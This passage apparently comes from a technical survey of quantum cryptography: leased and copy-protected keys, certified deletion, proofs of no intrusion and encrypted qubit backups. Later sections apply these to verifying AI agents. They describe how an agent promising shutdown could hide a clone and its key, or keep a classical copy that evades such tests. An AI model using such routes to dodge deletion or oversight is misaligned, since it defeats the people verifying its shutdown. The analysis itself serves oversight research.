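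To run the program, the lessee feeds the coset states and x into the obfuscated program and measures only the output, which leaves the states intact, as with a copy-protected key. To delete the program, the lessee measures all the qubits in the diagonal basis and sends the results to the lessor as a certificate. The results give a string from A⊥ + s′ for each state. The lessor can publish an obfuscated program that tests for these strings, so anyone can check the certificate.

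The obfuscated program must also recognise strings in A + s, but if its code contained that set, anyone who broke the obfuscation years later could work out the mask. The lessor instead gives the program a description of A and of a larger set that contains A + s. With 512 qubits per bit, A + s has 2²⁵⁶ strings and the larger set has 2³⁸⁴. A random string falls in the larger set with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the check still catches tampering. But the larger set contains 2¹²⁸ shifted copies of A, and the code does not show which one is A + s. After deletion, the mask stays hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power.

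The full encoding has a selector bit and two slots, the first holding the program and the second blank. The proof must replace one program with another bit by bit, and a half-replaced program would behave like neither. It therefore writes the new program into the blank slot, switches the selector, overwrites the first slot and switches back. The second slot doubles the size of the encoding, bringing a program of a million bits to about a billion qubits.

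The guarantee covers two programs whose outputs differ on only one input, which nobody can feasibly find even by studying the code of both. The lessor leases one of them. The lessee produces a valid certificate, then learns the input and tries to say which program it was. Bartusek and colleagues prove that the lessee can do almost no better than guess. The programs may also differ on several inputs, provided that those inputs are few and hard to find.

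For example, a game might show a secret message when the player enters a code that its publisher will announce next month. The game stores only a hash of the code, so nobody can find it by reading the program. A player who returns the game before the announcement cannot use the code to get the message, whatever software they run. The guarantee does not cover the rest of the game, because the player may already have seen and recorded it.

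This is a severe limitation for an agent. Almost anyone can think up the questions and tasks that people give it, so they are not hard-to-find inputs, and the theorem does not prevent a lessee from keeping a good imitation that answers them. The theorem does protect the way the code is written. After deletion, even someone with unlimited computing power cannot tell which of two programs with identical behaviour the lessee had.

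The construction assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, but some restricted cases need much less. *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (Broadbent, Jeffery and colleagues, 2021) shows how to lease compute-and-compare programs, such as password checkers, without any computational assumption.

General programs can be leased assuming that LWE is hard, if the lessor, Alice, takes part in every run. Bob holds the program in encrypted form and computes on it, and Alice decrypts each output, so she can limit the number of runs or charge for each one. Bartusek and colleagues found that earlier protocols of this type failed against a dishonest Bob. He could send Alice a superposition of a real and a dummy ciphertext and learn a secret bit from whether her decryption disturbed it. In their protocol, Bob must first prove that he ran the agreed computation on the right ciphertext. After a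 valid deletion, Bob learns nothing more about the program even if all of Alice's keys leak.

### How to lease a decryption key

The stricter definition suits cryptographic keys well, because a lessor can always test a former lessee with a fresh ciphertext. *Revocable Cryptography from Learning with Errors* (Ananth, Poremba and Vaikuntanathan, 2023) gives the example of an employee who lends a colleague her decryption key while she is on holiday. When she returns, she wants to be sure that he cannot read new messages, though he may remember the old ones.

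Their scheme adapts Dual-Regev, an existing encryption method. The public key consists of a matrix A and a vector y, and a private key is any vector x of small whole numbers with Ax = y modulo q. As an example far too small to be secure, let q = 97, A = (12, 35, 50) and y = 47. Then (1, 1, 0) is a private key, because 12 + 35 = 47. So is (2, 2, 1), because 24 + 70 + 50 = 144, which equals 47 modulo 97.

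To encrypt the bit 1, the sender multiplies A and y by a random number, here 20, and adds a small error to each result. The sender also adds 48, about half of 97, to the last number. With errors of 1, 0, 1 and 1, the ciphertext is (47, 21, 31) and 19. To decrypt it with (1, 1, 0), the receiver computes 19 − (47 + 21), which is 48 modulo 97. With (2, 2, 1), the result is 46. Both are closer to 48 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

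The leased key is a superposition of all the short solutions. Each solution decrypts a correctly generated ciphertext to the same bit, so the lessee can decrypt without disturbing the superposition. To end the lease, the lessee returns the state and the lessor tests whether it is still the original superposition. In a second version, the lessor hides a pattern in the phases of the superposition (the signs or complex factors on its terms). The lessee ends the lease by measuring in a basis that reveals this pattern but destroys the solutions, and returns only the classical result.

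The proof for the first version starts with a hypothetical lessee who returns the correct state but can still decrypt. One could then extract a short solution from what the lessee kept and, with reasonable probability, get a different one by measuring the returned state. Subtracting one from the other gives a short vector that A maps to zero. In the example, (2, 2, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1), and 12 + 35 + 50 = 97, which is 0 modulo 97. For a large matrix, finding such a vector is the *short integer solution* problem, whose hardness is closely linked to that of LWE.

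Unless an additional conjecture is true, the 2023 proof applies only to lessees who are almost certain to pass the return check, and not to a cheat who passes one time in ten. According to *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption*, Ananth, Hu and Huang later removed the need for the conjecture, and Agrawal and colleagues showed how to lease decryption keys for a system built from any public-key encryption scheme. Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa showed how to lease signing keys under standard assumptions. A company could lease a signing key to an employee and take it back when they leave, although signatures already made would remain valid.

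Unlike certified deletion of data, key leasing cannot have everlasting security. A lessee who returns a key is in the same position as someone who never had one, and anyone with unlimited computing power can calculate a private key from the public key.

A dishonest sender can damage a leased key. In the example, the ciphertext consisting of (0, 0, 48) and 0 decrypts to 0 under the key (1, 1, 0) but to 49, and therefore to the bit 1, under the key (2, 2, 1). Reading the bit eliminates part of the superposition, so an honest lessee may fail the return check. *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (2026) notes that existing schemes for leased and copy-protected decryption keys do not withstand such attacks, and develops leasable trapdoor functions in response. Noise can have a similar effect, and *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key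 encryption* (Xu and Takeuchi, 2026) proposes the first scheme that tolerates it.

### The same key under copy-protection

A pirate who measures the Dual-Regev key gets a complete private key in ordinary numbers, such as (1, 1, 0). The pirate can send copies to any number of people, who can then read every message. The only penalty is that the pirate can no longer return the quantum key. By contrast, a copy-protected key that has been measured is almost certain to fail on any new ciphertext.

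| | Leased key | Copy-protected key |
|---|---|---|
| Can two people decrypt at the same time? | yes, until the return | no |
| What does the owner find out? | whether the key came back | nothing, unless the owner asks for it back |
| Main assumption | LWE, or any secure public-key encryption | indistinguishability obfuscation |

Copy-protection also makes leasing possible. The owner asks for the key back and tests whether it decrypts. If it does, the former holder cannot have another working key, because copy-protection prevents anyone from making two working keys from one.

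Leasing is therefore adequate when the lessor can make it expensive not to return the key, for instance by holding a deposit. If the lessee is willing to lose the deposit, the lessor discovers the problem only when the key isn't returned, and by then many people may have it.

### Lessors without quantum equipment

Even when the certificate is classical, the lessor usually has to prepare a quantum key and send it. Chardouvelis and colleagues removed this requirement for decryption keys, assuming that LWE is hard. The lessor and lessee exchange only classical messages, and the lessee's machine produces the quantum key without the lessee learning how to make another.

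*The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, October 2026) gives a general method for returning a leased quantum key through classical messages. It works for any key-leasing scheme in which the lessor could efficiently check a returned quantum key. The lessor holds a private checking key, and the two parties exchange classical messages to run the check jointly on the lessee's machine. The lessor learns only whether the quantum key passed, and the protocol discards that key. The lessee sees neither the checking key nor the details of the computation.

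Testing a quantum computation usually destroys its result. Earlier protocols therefore required many copies of the state, tested all but one and used the last, so a cheater who spoiled one of N copies escaped detection with probability about 1/N. Kalai and colleagues test a state without destroying it and then continue the computation on it, which makes the loss of security negligible. Their method also lets a classical lessor deliver any key state that it knows how to prepare efficiently using only real-number operations. Like the scheme of Chardouvelis and colleagues, it assumes only the hardness of LWE.

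### Many keys and colluding users

A service that sells trial subscriptions leases keys to many customers, who may pool them. Security against collusion means that a group that returns all its keys can no longer decrypt. The service could give each customer a key from a separate leasing scheme and encrypt every message once per customer, but with 1,000 customers this makes each ciphertext 1,000 times as long. The scheme in *PKE and ABE with Collusion-Resistant Secure Key Leasing* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu, 2025) avoids this growth and relies only on the hardness of LWE. It stays secure even if the group can submit keys and see whether the lessor accepts them.

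Separate schemes do not help with pseudorandom functions, because every leased key must compute the same function. In the scheme of Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa, the lessor creates many pairs of ordinary keys. The lessee receives only one key from some pairs and a superposition of both keys from others. The proof requires some pairs for which the lessee has seen only one key. If a hundred lessees colluded and their keys used independent random choices, they could almost certainly see both keys of every pair.

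*Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* solves this with *traitor tracing*, a classical technique in which a broadcaster gives every customer a differently marked key and can recover at least one of the marks from any pirate program. Each component of a leased key is an equal superposition of two marked keys, with a plus or minus sign between them that only the lessor knows. A valid deletion certificate has to be consistent with the sign. If a group returns all its keys but can still compute the function, the signs can be recovered from its certificates and a mark from its pirate program. But measuring a mark destroys the sign, and the paper proves that nobody can produce one mark and all the right signs with probability much above one half. Repeating this over many components makes the group's chance of success negligible. The number of signing keys is unlimited,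 but for pseudorandom functions the lessor has to set a maximum number of keys in advance.

*Multi-Copy Security in Quantum Cryptography and More* (Cakan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to turn schemes for one decryption key into schemes for many. This method produced the first collusion-resistant leasing scheme in which the lessor needs no quantum equipment. These results apply to keys that the lessor prepares independently. Ananth and Goldin say their method for distributing identical quantum states also works for leased keys, but they do not give a formal proof.

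All these guarantees require the group to return every key. If ten customers return nine keys and keep one, they can still decrypt. In a scheme such as Dual-Regev, they can also measure the remaining key and give everyone classical copies. Collusion-resistant copy-protection would leave them with only one working key to share.

### What the lessor keeps

The lessor needs a trapdoor to check a returned Dual-Regev key. This trapdoor is a set of short vectors generated together with the matrix A. Ananth and colleagues show that it also lets the lessor prepare the leased key again from scratch, so the lessor can make as many keys as it likes, before or after the return. Anyone who has the trapdoor can decrypt the messages, so the lessor must keep it secret for as long as they need to stay confidential.

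In *Software with Certified Deletion*, the lessor can publish the information needed to check a certificate, so it doesn't have to store a secret for that purpose. But the lessor had the program in readable form before encoding it, and the protocol doesn't force it to delete that version. The same is true of a lessor with only classical equipment, because it has to know a classical description of any state it prepares on the lessee's machine.

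An agent that leases out its own code can therefore check what the other party has given up, but cannot prove that it has no copy itself. The same is true of an agent that sends its code out under certified deletion.

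## Proofs that stored quantum data has not been stolen

A deletion certificate shows that nobody, including the owner, can decrypt a ciphertext any more. After a break-in at a storage company, an owner usually wants to keep the data and find out whether the intruder has it too. In *Proofs of No Intrusion* (2025, published at Eurocrypt 2026), Goyal and Raizes point out that all 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach affects their personal information, but no test of a classical file can show whether an intruder copied it. For quantum data, they designed a test that a client can run remotely from an ordinary computer, as often as it likes, without losing the data.

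### Checking a certificate without measuring it

The remote test grew out of one that a server can run on itself. *Unbounded Leakage-Resilience and Leakage-Detection in a Quantum World* (Çakan, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) derived that earlier test from certified deletion. To delete a ciphertext, the server processes the qubits and measures them, and the results form the certificate. To test the ciphertext, it does the same processing but skips the measurement, which leaves a superposition of possible certificates. It then runs the checking program on this superposition, measures only the program's yes-or-no output, and runs every step backwards.

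Measuring the four-qubit coset state used earlier in the diagonal basis gives one of four valid certificates. A test can measure only whether the certificate would be valid, without measuring which one it is. If nobody has touched the state, the result is certain to be yes, so the test leaves the state unchanged. If an intruder has measured the qubits in the computational basis and got 0010, the server is left with |0010⟩. In the diagonal basis, this is an equal superposition of all 16 strings, only four of which are valid, so the test passes one time in four. With a few hundred qubits, it would almost never pass.

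The general proof covers subtler thefts by showing that they would let a recipient cheat in a way that certified deletion rules out. If an intruder could take enough to read the message and leave behind a state that passes, a recipient could set that same part aside, measure a valid certificate from the rest, and read the message once the key was revealed.

An intruder may be unable to steal qubits. Someone who records a machine's power consumption or timing, for example, gets only classical data. Çakan and colleagues construct decryption keys that stay secure however much of this data an intruder can feasibly collect. They start from copy-protected keys. If a classical recording were enough to decrypt, the intruder could copy it to make many working keys, which copy-protection prevents. The construction assumes indistinguishability obfuscation.

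The local test is evidence only for whoever runs it. A client with a quantum computer and a quantum channel could ask for the state, test it and send it back. A client with neither can only receive a certificate produced by measuring the state, and that measurement destroys the data.

### A test over a classical connection

Goyal and Raizes store each message with a coset state, which has a hidden subspace A and two hidden shifts, s and s′. The client computes a mask from A and s′ and adds it to the message. It gives the server the coset state, an ordinary encryption of A and the masked message, and a homomorphic encryption of a correction that starts at zero. Someone with the decryption key learns A, measures the state in the diagonal basis, and computes the mask from the result. The client keeps only a short seed and a counter, from which it can regenerate A and s for any ciphertext, so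 its storage does not grow with the data.

The test has five steps:

1. The client picks a random larger subspace T that contains A and sends the server a homomorphically encrypted description of it.
2. The server computes on this description and obtains a coset state for T with two random shifts, u and w. It cannot read T, u or w, but it sends back an encrypted record from which the client learns both shifts.
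3. The server adds the stored string to the new string in every branch of the superposition, measures the new register in the computational basis, and sends the client the result v.
4. The client accepts if v ⊕ u lies in T + s.
5. The client sends w under homomorphic encryption, and the server adds it to the encrypted correction.

The measurement in step 3 is harmless because every string in A is also in T. The new register ends up with the same set of strings whichever stored string the server adds, so v gives no information about which one it was. The addition's only side effect is on the signs of the superposition, where it changes the stored state's second shift from s′ to s′ ⊕ w, so the client has to send a correction.

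In the four-qubit example, A consists of 0000, 1010, 0111 and 1101, s is 1000 and s′ is 0001. Suppose T is the set of strings with an even number of 1s in the first three places, u is 0100 and w is 1001. The stored strings and the strings in the new state all have an odd number of 1s in those places, so the sum of a stored string and a new one has an even number. The server measures one of these sums, say 0110. The client adds u and gets 0010, then accepts because 0010 is in T + s, the set of strings with an odd number of 1s in the first three places.

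The mask in this example has two bits, computed from the second shift, s′. The first bit is 1 if s′ and 1010 both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. The second bit is computed the same way with 0111. When s′ is 0001, the mask is 01. After the test, s′ is 0001 ⊕ 1001 = 1000, which gives 10. Applying the same rule to the correction 1001 gives 11, and 10 ⊕ 11 = 01 restores the original mask.

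In the full scheme, a 300-qubit state protects a 100-bit message. T contains 2¹⁵⁰ of the 2³⁰⁰ possible strings, so a server that answers at random passes with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The client cannot announce w, because that could expose T and make later tests insecure. Homomorphic encryption lets the server keep a running total of the corrections without reading it.

### The hacker and the final test

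In the security game, a single adversary controls both the server and the hacker, so the guarantee holds even if the two collude. The server receives an encryption of a random message and has to pass any number of tests. At some point it gives part of what it holds to the hacker and keeps the rest, and the two cannot communicate afterwards. The client then tests the server one last time. The hacker receives the decryption key and the client's verification key and guesses the message, using unlimited computing power. The adversary wins if the server passes and the guess is right. Goyal and Raizes prove that the adversary wins with negligible probability as long as its computing power is limited until the final test ends.

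Their proof relies on certified deletion for coset states, which implies that one party cannot produce a string from A + s while another finds one from A⊥ + s′. The hacker needs the second string to compute the mask. But passing the test only shows that the server can produce a string from the larger set T + s. The proof gets from T + s to A + s with an analogue of the Chinese remainder theorem. A number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15. Similarly, strings from T₁ + s and T₂ + s yield a string from A + s if T₁ and T₂ have only A in common. Using two such subspaces openly would reveal A, so the proof instead tests the server with a decoy that contains only part of A, and shows that the server cannot distinguish the decoy from a genuine challenge.

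The client learns from a pass only that, at the time of the test, nobody separate from whoever answered could read the message. The server may no longer have the data. If it measures its state in the computational basis and writes down the result, say 0010, it can add that string to each new state and pass every later test, although it has destroyed the message. The data may also have been moved. A hacker who takes the whole state and answers the client through the server's connection will pass, because the state is still in one piece.

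The theorem covers only attempts to recover the whole message, as did the first bounds for uncloneable encryption. According to Kalai and Raizes, if a hash function is treated as perfectly random, the scheme meets the stronger requirement that the hacker cannot tell two messages apart.

### Keys, tokens and public tests

The test for ciphertexts needs only fully homomorphic encryption, which cryptographers can build from LWE. Indistinguishability obfuscation allows a simpler test. The client hides a random password in an obfuscated program that outputs the password only when given a string from A + s. The server runs the program on its coset state and sends back the password. This leaves the state intact, as decryption with a copy-protected key does, so no correction is necessary.

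Anyone can run a test of this kind on a copy-protected decryption key by encrypting a random message under the public key and asking the holder to decrypt it. If the holder succeeds, nobody else has a working key at that moment. Unlike the test for ciphertexts, this one also shows that the holder's key works.

Goyal and Raizes extend the idea to signature tokens, quantum states that let their holder sign one message on somebody else's behalf. The holder could prove possession by signing a message, but that would use up the token, whereas the new test leaves it intact. The tests for keys and tokens both assume indistinguishability obfuscation, which the keys and tokens already require.

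*How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing it* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, February 2026) gives a more general method that also relies on LWE. It works for any encryption scheme with classical deletion certificates that anyone can check. The server computes a superposition of certificates, proves to the client that it knows a valid one, and then undoes the computation. Anyone can run this test, whereas Goyal and Raizes's test for ciphertexts requires the client's seed.

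Such a proof seems to conflict with the no-cloning theorem. Cryptographers usually prove that someone knows a thing by showing how to extract it from them, and if the server also kept its state intact, the extraction would have made a copy. Kalai and colleagues avoid this with a function that the client can set up in two ways. The first lets the client help the server recover its superposition after the proof. In the second, the function singles out one certificate, which the client can read with a trapdoor. Each run uses only one version, so extraction and preservation never happen together. The server cannot tell which version it has.

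Kalai and Raizes combined this method with their classical upload in September 2026, so a client with no quantum equipment can now test its stored data as well as delete it.

### Testing an agent that is still running

If an agent's program were in a suitable quantum form, an overseer could test it between runs and then let the agent keep running. Çakan and colleagues show that if a lessor can use a published key to check a leased program on its return, the same check can be run during the lease and then undone. They obtain such tests for pseudorandom functions, point functions and compute-and-compare programs, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, but no theorem of this kind covers a trained AI model.

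Suppose that an overseer could nevertheless test an agent on the first of every month. A pass on 1 June would mean that nobody had split off a second working program by that date, whether in May or a year earlier. It would rule this out for outsiders, the hosting company and the agent itself, without access logs or cameras. A theft on 2 June would go unnoticed until the test on 1 July.

The test detects only information taken from the quantum state. An agent that has an earlier classical copy of itself, or has written its plans and memories to an ordinary file, will still pass.

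The tests also assume a fixed state that the client can describe, whereas an agent's memories change as it works. An October 2026 protocol by Kalai and colleagues deals with part of this problem. It lets a classical client keep private quantum memory on someone else's machine through a long series of computations, with a check between steps that nobody has tampered with the memory. But the client chooses every computation, so an overseer who used this protocol would be operating the agent, not just inspecting it.

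The agent would have to trust the overseer. In Goyal and Raizes's protocol, a malicious client could replace T with a set that contains only the all-zero string. The server would not notice, because it cannot read the encrypted description. Its measurement would single out one stored string and destroy whatever the state held in the other basis. The guarantee that data survives the test therefore assumes an honest client. In their February paper, Kalai and colleagues sketch two possible defences against a malicious client but leave the details to future work.

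### Encrypted backups

Even a state that passes every test exists in only one copy, so one hardware fault could destroy it. *Encrypted Qubits can be Cloned* (Yamaguchi and Kempf, 2025) showed that a limited kind of backup is possible, even though the no-cloning theorem seems to rule out backups. An owner can turn one qubit into any number of encrypted clones and later decrypt any one of them, which makes the others useless. The paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in January 2026, and TechTarget's *Solving quantum computing's longstanding no-cloning problem* quotes Kempf comparing it to "a quantum Dropbox".

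To make three clones, the owner prepares three entangled pairs, each with a signal qubit and a noise qubit, and lets the original qubit interact with the three signal qubits. This produces an equal superposition of four branches, one for each Pauli operator. These operators can act on a qubit as well as describe a measurement: I leaves it alone, X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, Z reverses the sign of |1⟩, and Y combines X and Z. In each branch, the same operator has acted on the original and on every signal qubit. Each signal qubit on its own is now completely random, whatever state the original was in. The owner sends the signal qubits to three storage companies, discards the original, and keeps the three noise qubits as the key.

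To decrypt the first clone, she combines it with all three noise qubits. The four operators leave the first pair in four perfectly distinguishable states, so this pair contains a record of the branch. The decryption uses this record, without measuring it, to undo the operator's effect on the other two pairs by acting on their noise qubits. The full decryption moves the original state into the first clone and leaves no information about that state in the other clones or the noise qubits.

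This is consistent with the no-cloning theorem because no two people can recover the state at once. One signal qubit cannot be enough to recover the state, since the others are just like it and would then also be enough. Every decryption also needs the key, and there is only one. The owner can reverse a decryption and decrypt a different clone, but she cannot have two decrypted at the same time.

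If two of the three companies fail, the owner can use the third clone. If she loses a noise qubit, she can use the signal qubit from the same pair instead, but losing both halves of any pair destroys the data. Having many clones makes the key long, but Yamaguchi and Kempf also describe a way to make clones of clones. Four rounds produce 81 clones and 80 noise qubits, and each clone needs only eight of the noise qubits.

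The clones protect a program in storage but not while it runs. Once the owner decrypts one to run it, the others no longer contain the program, so she would lose it in a crash unless she had already encrypted it again.

Such backups change what it means to have no copies, because an agent stored as three encrypted clones is in three places but only one party can open it at a time. Proofs of no intrusion allow for this, since the adversary in the security game may process the state in any way physics permits, including encrypted cloning. A server that gives a hacker one clone and keeps the noise qubits can still pass the test, and it should, because the hacker cannot read the clone. If the server later reverses its own decryption and sends the hacker the noise qubits, the hacker can read the data, but the server handed it over after the test.

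An agent that promises to shut down has to meet a stricter standard, because it could surrender two of its three clones, keep the third with the noise qubits, and lose nothing. Having no copies must therefore mean that nobody could recover the agent even by pooling everything outside the verifier's control. A deletion certificate meets this standard for the quantum state, because to produce one the agent would have to combine a clone with the key and measure the result, which would make its other clones useless.

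## Whether an agent could consist of quantum states

Certificates and tests cover only what is in a quantum state, so they would be most useful for an agent that existed only as quantum states. Several authors have asked whether such an agent is possible, though they were mostly considering human minds. Some conclude that a system made only of quantum states could not deliberate. Another objection is that even if such a system could deliberate, whoever ran the hardware could gradually copy it.

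### An agent with no classical parts

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (October 2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a purely quantum system cannot be an agent. They call a system purely quantum if it changes only through reversible operations and nothing, including its surroundings, ever measures it. The surroundings of a large object in effect measure it constantly. This process, called decoherence, singles out one basis in which the object has definite properties that anyone can copy. Without decoherence, the agent faces unknown states in no particular basis and, by the no-cloning theorem, cannot copy them perfectly.

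An agent in their sense must meet three conditions:

1. It can build a world-model, an internal representation of its surroundings and its own place in them.
2. It can use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions.
3. It can reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Suppose the chance of rain is 80 per cent, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth +5. Walking is then worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, which the person compares with the value of taking the bus. Both values are calculated from the same information about the morning, so a computer would read the same stored data twice, which in effect copies it. A thermostat applies one fixed rule to one reading and doesn't need to read it twice, so the argument does not rule out a purely quantum thermostat.

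The first condition fails because the agent cannot copy an unknown state from its surroundings. It could swap the state into its own memory, but that would remove the state from the surroundings. A model of the state would then help the agent act on what remains only if the surroundings contain other systems in the same state.

The second condition requires a copy of the model for each action the agent considers. The agent might try to use fewer copies by applying two actions to one copy in superposition, but this gives the sum of the two outcomes, which doesn't show which action produced which outcome.

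Adlam and colleagues examine the third condition separately by giving the agent unlimited copies of the unknown state. The agent's goal is to turn a qubit into |0⟩, and it can leave the qubit alone or swap |0⟩ and |1⟩. It tries each action on a test copy, then uses the two test qubits to control what happens to a third copy. If only the unswapped test qubit is |0⟩, the circuit leaves the third copy alone, and if only the swapped one is |0⟩, the circuit applies the swap to the third copy.

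This works perfectly when the unknown state is |0⟩ or |1⟩. But suppose the state is √(3/4)|0⟩ + √(1/4)|1⟩. Leaving it alone is better, since a measurement would then give 0 with probability 75 per cent, compared with 25 per cent after a swap. The test qubits are now in a superposition of all four possible verdicts. Because quantum operations are linear, the circuit acts on each verdict separately. The right verdict has a weight of 9/16, the wrong one 1/16, and the two ties, for which the circuit applies an even blend of both actions, 6/16. The third copy ends up as |0⟩ with probability

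9/16 × 0.75 + 1/16 × 0.25 + 6/16 × 0.5 = 0.625.

The agent would have done better to leave every qubit alone than to deliberate. Adlam and colleagues prove that no tie-breaking rule makes such a circuit select the better action for every input.

Approximate copies do not solve the agent's problem. The best machine that turns one unknown qubit into M equally good copies gives each a fidelity of (2M + 1)/(3M). That is 5/6 for two copies, 0.7 for ten, and close to 2/3 for a large number, whereas a randomly chosen state has a fidelity of 1/2 on average. The more actions the agent considers, the worse each copy of its model becomes. It could make one copy better than the others, but then a good action might look worse than a bad one because it was tested on a worse copy.

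Adlam and colleagues also calculated how four small circuits would perform on 26 input states. The average fidelity with the desired result was between 0.66 and 0.69, whether the circuits received perfect copies or clones. A circuit that tested only one action did as well on average as one that compared two. Adlam and colleagues say better circuits may exist.

The argument about the third condition is weaker if the agent has many copies, because better circuits then exist. The proof allows only one test per action, but an agent could test each action on 20 copies, count the successes without measuring them, and apply the action with the higher count. These steps are all reversible. In the example above, they reduce the combined weight of ties and wrong results from 7/16 to about 0.06 per cent. Linearity still prevents a perfect choice for every input, but the remaining mistakes occur mostly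 on inputs where the two actions are almost equally good.

Deliberation also needs less copying than Adlam and colleagues suppose. They point out that an agent must undo one calculation on an unknown state before using the state in another, and say that this erases the result. But if the result is nearly certain, the agent can save it before undoing the calculation, as the user of a copy-protected program does. It could therefore use a single uncopyable world-model to predict what would happen if it walked, and then what would happen if it took the bus.

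Such an agent would need questions and answers in a known basis, and Adlam and colleagues accept that a known basis makes agency possible. An agent that knows the basis of every state around it can copy those states freely, compare actions and always pick the best. They regard such an agent as hardly different from a classical one. Their result therefore rules out an agent with no classical resources, but not a classical agent with an uncopyable component. A proof of deletion depends on what that component holds, because an agent can copy anything it stores in a basis it knows.

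### Copying a mind by watching it run

The no-cloning theorem might not prevent a host from copying a quantum agent. In *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain*, Gidney (2016) argues that a copier could learn about a brain that depends on quantum information by waiting for its details to affect its behaviour. Any detail that does so must eventually influence a measurement, and the result reveals something about that detail. Details that never affect behaviour can hardly be essential to the brain's identity.

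Suppose an agent keeps one secret qubit on Eve's quantum computer. The qubit is in the state |−⟩, but Eve doesn't know this and performs only the operations the agent requests.

1. The agent asks her to apply Z, which reverses the sign of |1⟩ and so turns |−⟩ into |+⟩. Eve has learned nothing about the state.
2. The agent asks her to measure the qubit in the computational basis. She gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, say 0.
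3. Eve now knows that the qubit is in the state |0⟩, and she can prepare as many others like it as she wants.

Eve has not violated the no-cloning theorem, because she did not clone |−⟩, which no longer exists. But the agent has lost |−⟩ too, and what it does next depends on a state that Eve can reproduce.

A more careful agent might avoid measuring the secret qubit directly. It could link the qubit to a second one, rotate the second so that its value matches the secret bit only 60 per cent of the time, and measure the second instead. Each result multiplies or divides the odds on the secret bit by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After 100 rounds, one result typically leads the other by about 20, so the odds are around 3,300 to 1. By then the secret qubit has settled close to |0⟩ or |1⟩, and Eve knows which. If the match were exactly 50 per cent, she would learn nothing, but the secret qubit would also have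 no influence on the results.

For a whole brain, Gidney proposes moving the n qubits that matter into a quantum computer and tracking them on a classical one. The classical computer stores a density matrix, a table of numbers that summarises what an observer knows about a quantum state. At first, the table represents complete ignorance. The classical computer applies each of the quantum computer's operations to the table, and after each measurement it discards the possibilities that the result excludes. After perhaps a month, the table should describe the current state well enough to be used to make copies. Anything that no measurement has touched by then is probably not very important.

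The first obstacle is the size of the table. It has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns for n qubits, so 40 qubits need about 10²⁴ entries, and each additional qubit quadruples that number. Gidney suspects that no efficient shortcut exists but does not prove it. An agent with a few hundred suitably entangled qubits might therefore be safe in practice, but only because Eve's computing power is limited.

The second obstacle is entanglement with something outside Eve's computer. Gidney imagines brains that exchange a few thousand entangled pairs whenever they meet. At the next meeting, each can check the other's identity by asking what result it would get from measuring a particular qubit in a particular basis. Eve cannot copy one half of such a pair, and each exchange adds new states that she doesn't know. This protection fails if Eve also hosts the other brains, and it covers only the agent's credentials.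 A copy without the pairs would fail the identity check but could still have the agent's skills and goals, which are what a partner in a merger would worry about.

Waiting a month also assumes that the agent uses every important detail within that time. In a comment on a talk by Aaronson, Jay objected that some qubits might matter only on rare occasions, such as an important decision. Eve would learn nothing about them until such an occasion arose.

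Copy-protection shows a more basic gap in the argument, because using a quantum state need not reveal it. A copy-protected decryption key affects every message its holder reads, but each measurement gives only the message and leaves the key's superposition intact. A host with unlimited computing power could still work out a replacement key. An efficient host learns only how the key behaves, and whether it can make a copy from that depends on whether the function is learnable. Gidney himself describes hiding a state from the computer that runs it as a cryptography problem, and points to quantum copy-protection and quantum money.

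### Whether being uncopyable matters to identity

Aaronson (2013) asks in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* whether physics prevents outsiders from copying and predicting a human brain. He thinks the question matters because copyable minds lead to puzzles about what a person should expect and do. For example, if a machine could "fax" someone to Mars by scanning them and building a duplicate there, somebody would have to decide what to do with the original on Earth.

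In another puzzle, which Aaronson adapts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an experimenter tosses a fair coin while you are unconscious. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each in an identical white room. If it lands tails, she wakes only you, also in a white room. Many people say that on waking you should still consider heads and tails equally likely. But if 999 of the thousand rooms used after heads are blue, and you again start from even odds, then waking in a white room makes tails a thousand times as likely as heads. Many people find that hard to accept too, and according to Bostrom it is inconsistent to insist on even odds in both cases.

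None of this arises if nobody can copy a mind. Quantum teleportation transfers a state using entanglement and a classical message, and destroys the original in the process, so a traveller teleported to Mars would leave no copy on Earth.

Aaronson considers whether the brain might amplify tiny quantum effects, though he does not think it is a quantum computer. For example, a single photon might disturb a few molecules near an ion channel and so affect whether a neuron fires. Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough for his purposes, because an outsider could still calculate the probabilities. He therefore supposes that some qubits, which he calls freebits, have survived from the early universe without leaving any trace from which an observer could work out even the probabilities. They have to be qubits because a sufficiently advanced observer could read a classical bit without disturbing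 it. Aaronson remains sceptical of this picture and says that discoveries in physics or neuroscience could refute it.

In *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, an after-dinner talk at the quantum cryptography conference QCRYPT, Aaronson (2016) said that if copying a person's identity required detail down to the molecular level, we would all, in effect, be "quantumly copy-protected software." Nanorobots could still scan a brain and make an extremely realistic copy, but it would not capture quite everything.

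Wei Dai, whose proposal for merging AIs started the discussion of hidden copies, replied to the 2013 essay in the LessWrong forum thread *Scott Aaronson on free will*. Dai argued that even if human minds are uncopyable, people will probably build copyable minds very similar to ours. Those minds will face the same puzzles and need answers that don't rely on being uncopyable. He added that Aaronson could not be sure that he was not such a mind himself, living in a simulation. Aaronson agreed that people should work on the puzzles directly, but suggested that copyable programs may have no conscious experience. He did not think that introspection could ever settle whether one is copyable. Dai answered that the theory would then not solve the problems that had prompted it.

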